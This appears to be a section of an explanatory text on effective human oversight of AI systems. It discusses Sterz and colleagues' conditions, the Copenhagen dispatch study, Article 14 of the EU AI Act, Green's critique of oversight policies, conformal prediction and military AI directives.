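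### What an overseer has to know

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button does not count.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including which risks are present and which action would reduce them.
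- Self-control: the overseer can choose an action and carry it out. Someone too tired or bored to pay attention cannot.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests.

Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. A hospital therefore cannot make a radiologist responsible for a classifier's errors just by assigning the task. If the radiologist had no way of knowing that an output was risky, the condition of epistemic access is not met.

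An overseer can have epistemic access without complete knowledge. At the new site, an overseer can override the classifier well without knowing about the snow, as long as they know that 40% of "wolf" outputs are wrong and that a second look usually helps. The person deciding whether to keep the classifier through the spring thaw would need to know more. Sterz and colleagues treat explanations as one possible way to provide access, alongside training, clear displays and expertise in the field.

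A reliable system may achieve nothing if overseers do not act on its outputs. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes a program in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Unaided dispatchers recognise about 75% of these cases. In a study of past calls, the program recognised more of them, and faster, and a randomised trial confirmed its performance. Yet dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those without them, because they rarely acted on the alerts adequately.

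The program gave no reasons or confidence score, so dispatchers could not easily judge an alert. Amann and colleagues identify lack of trust as a possible cause, but also mention the many false alarms. Cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of calls, which makes false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose there are 100 arrests among 10,000 calls, and the program flags 85 of them along with 3% of the other calls. It would raise 297 false alarms, and only 22% of its alerts would be right.

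Even so, the dispatcher should follow up on each alert, because asking again whether the patient is breathing takes seconds, and survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without chest compressions. Dispatchers might have done this more often if they had seen which words triggered the alert. The trial did not test that, and training or fewer false alarms might have worked as well. It showed that a hospital or emergency service has to test the system with the people who use it.

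### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies
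- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its outputs correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article generally also requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for its rules on most high-risk uses, and August 2027 for its rules on AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

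This list does not give overseers a right to learn the basis of every output. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what overseers should take into account. A provider could argue that good test results for each kind of patient show a system's limitations better than heatmaps do. The wording on automation bias is also weaker than it may appear, since someone can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it.

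Sterz and colleagues criticise the list as a loose collection that ranges from a stop button to a vague duty to understand limitations. They point out that it singles out one psychological bias among many and does not mention understanding the system's inputs. This omission matters for recognition systems because an overseer who knows that a program also receives the scanner settings can suspect those settings when an output looks wrong.

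It is also unclear how anyone would check compliance. Langer and colleagues compare two ways to test for it. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. Researchers could instead have overseers monitor the system for a set time and count the errors they catch. The checklist is cheap, but an overseer who catches no errors could still pass it. The experiment takes expertise and money, and its results may not apply to another workplace.

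The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which does not interpret the law, includes the belief that explanations improve oversight in a list of flawed assumptions. Explanations may clarify routine outputs without revealing that a system cannot handle an unusual case. They can also make people too confident, a concern that some experiments with clinicians support. The paper objects to relying on explanations as a safeguard, but it still recommends that systems provide a clear rationale and a confidence score.

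Several of the EDPS's examples involve overseers who lacked power or the right incentives. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted job seekers into three groups for different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides. A better explanation of how the program sorted people would not have removed those obstacles. The EDPS adds that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, an organisation should treat the system as if it made the decisions itself.

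### Green's objection

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world. Green found that they assume people can judge an algorithm's output at the moment of decision, which most of the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. Such policies can make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that a person will supposedly catch its mistakes, then blame that person when they do not.

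Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only with approval. Adding an overseer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violates basic rights or is badly suited to the decision.

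Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught automated errors in some studies, and researchers are learning which conditions help. They warn against rejecting oversight before anyone has defined when it is effective. They also point to designs that give people a narrower task. In conformal prediction, a classifier returns a set of labels C(x) for an input x, with a guarantee about the correct label y:

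P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

If α is 0.05, the set contains the correct label at least 95% of the time. If the set has only one label, the system accepts it automatically. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people working from such sets have been more accurate.

A spurious cue can defeat this design too, because the guarantee depends on new inputs resembling those used to set up the system. The snow classifier could meet the guarantee at its original site while giving every photograph a single label. Like a system that learns when to defer, it would then send no photographs from the new site to a person.

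Green would allow oversight that has passed a test, so the successful results do not refute Green's objection. The Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, provides this kind of evidence for one way of combining radiologists and AI. Green's proposal applies to the overseer the standard that reliabilists apply to the machine, and it is more demanding than Article 14, which does not expressly require proof that overseers catch errors. The objection is strongest against laws that treat a person's presence as a safeguard in itself, and weaker against organisations that measure what their overseers achieve and withdraw the system if they achieve too little.

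### Weapons that recognise targets

A weapon that relies on a spurious cue to recognise targets could attack the wrong people. The January 2023 revision of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not require a person to approve every target.

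The directive calls for both reliability and understanding. Weapons must undergo realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt. Their controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, clearly show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. None of these provisions requires the system to show an operator why it classified a particular object as a tank.

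Adaptive opponents matter to the dispute about reliability because they may deliberately change the conditions under which a classifier passed its tests, which a hospital's patients do not try to do. An enemy who learned that a detector relied on shadows or paint, for example, could alter them. Testers who know what the detector relies on can try such changes first, but an operator with a few seconds to decide could do much less with the same information.

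International commitments are vaguer still. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published this commitment. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports a broader understanding, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November. Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Neither commitment specifies what the people involved would have to know.
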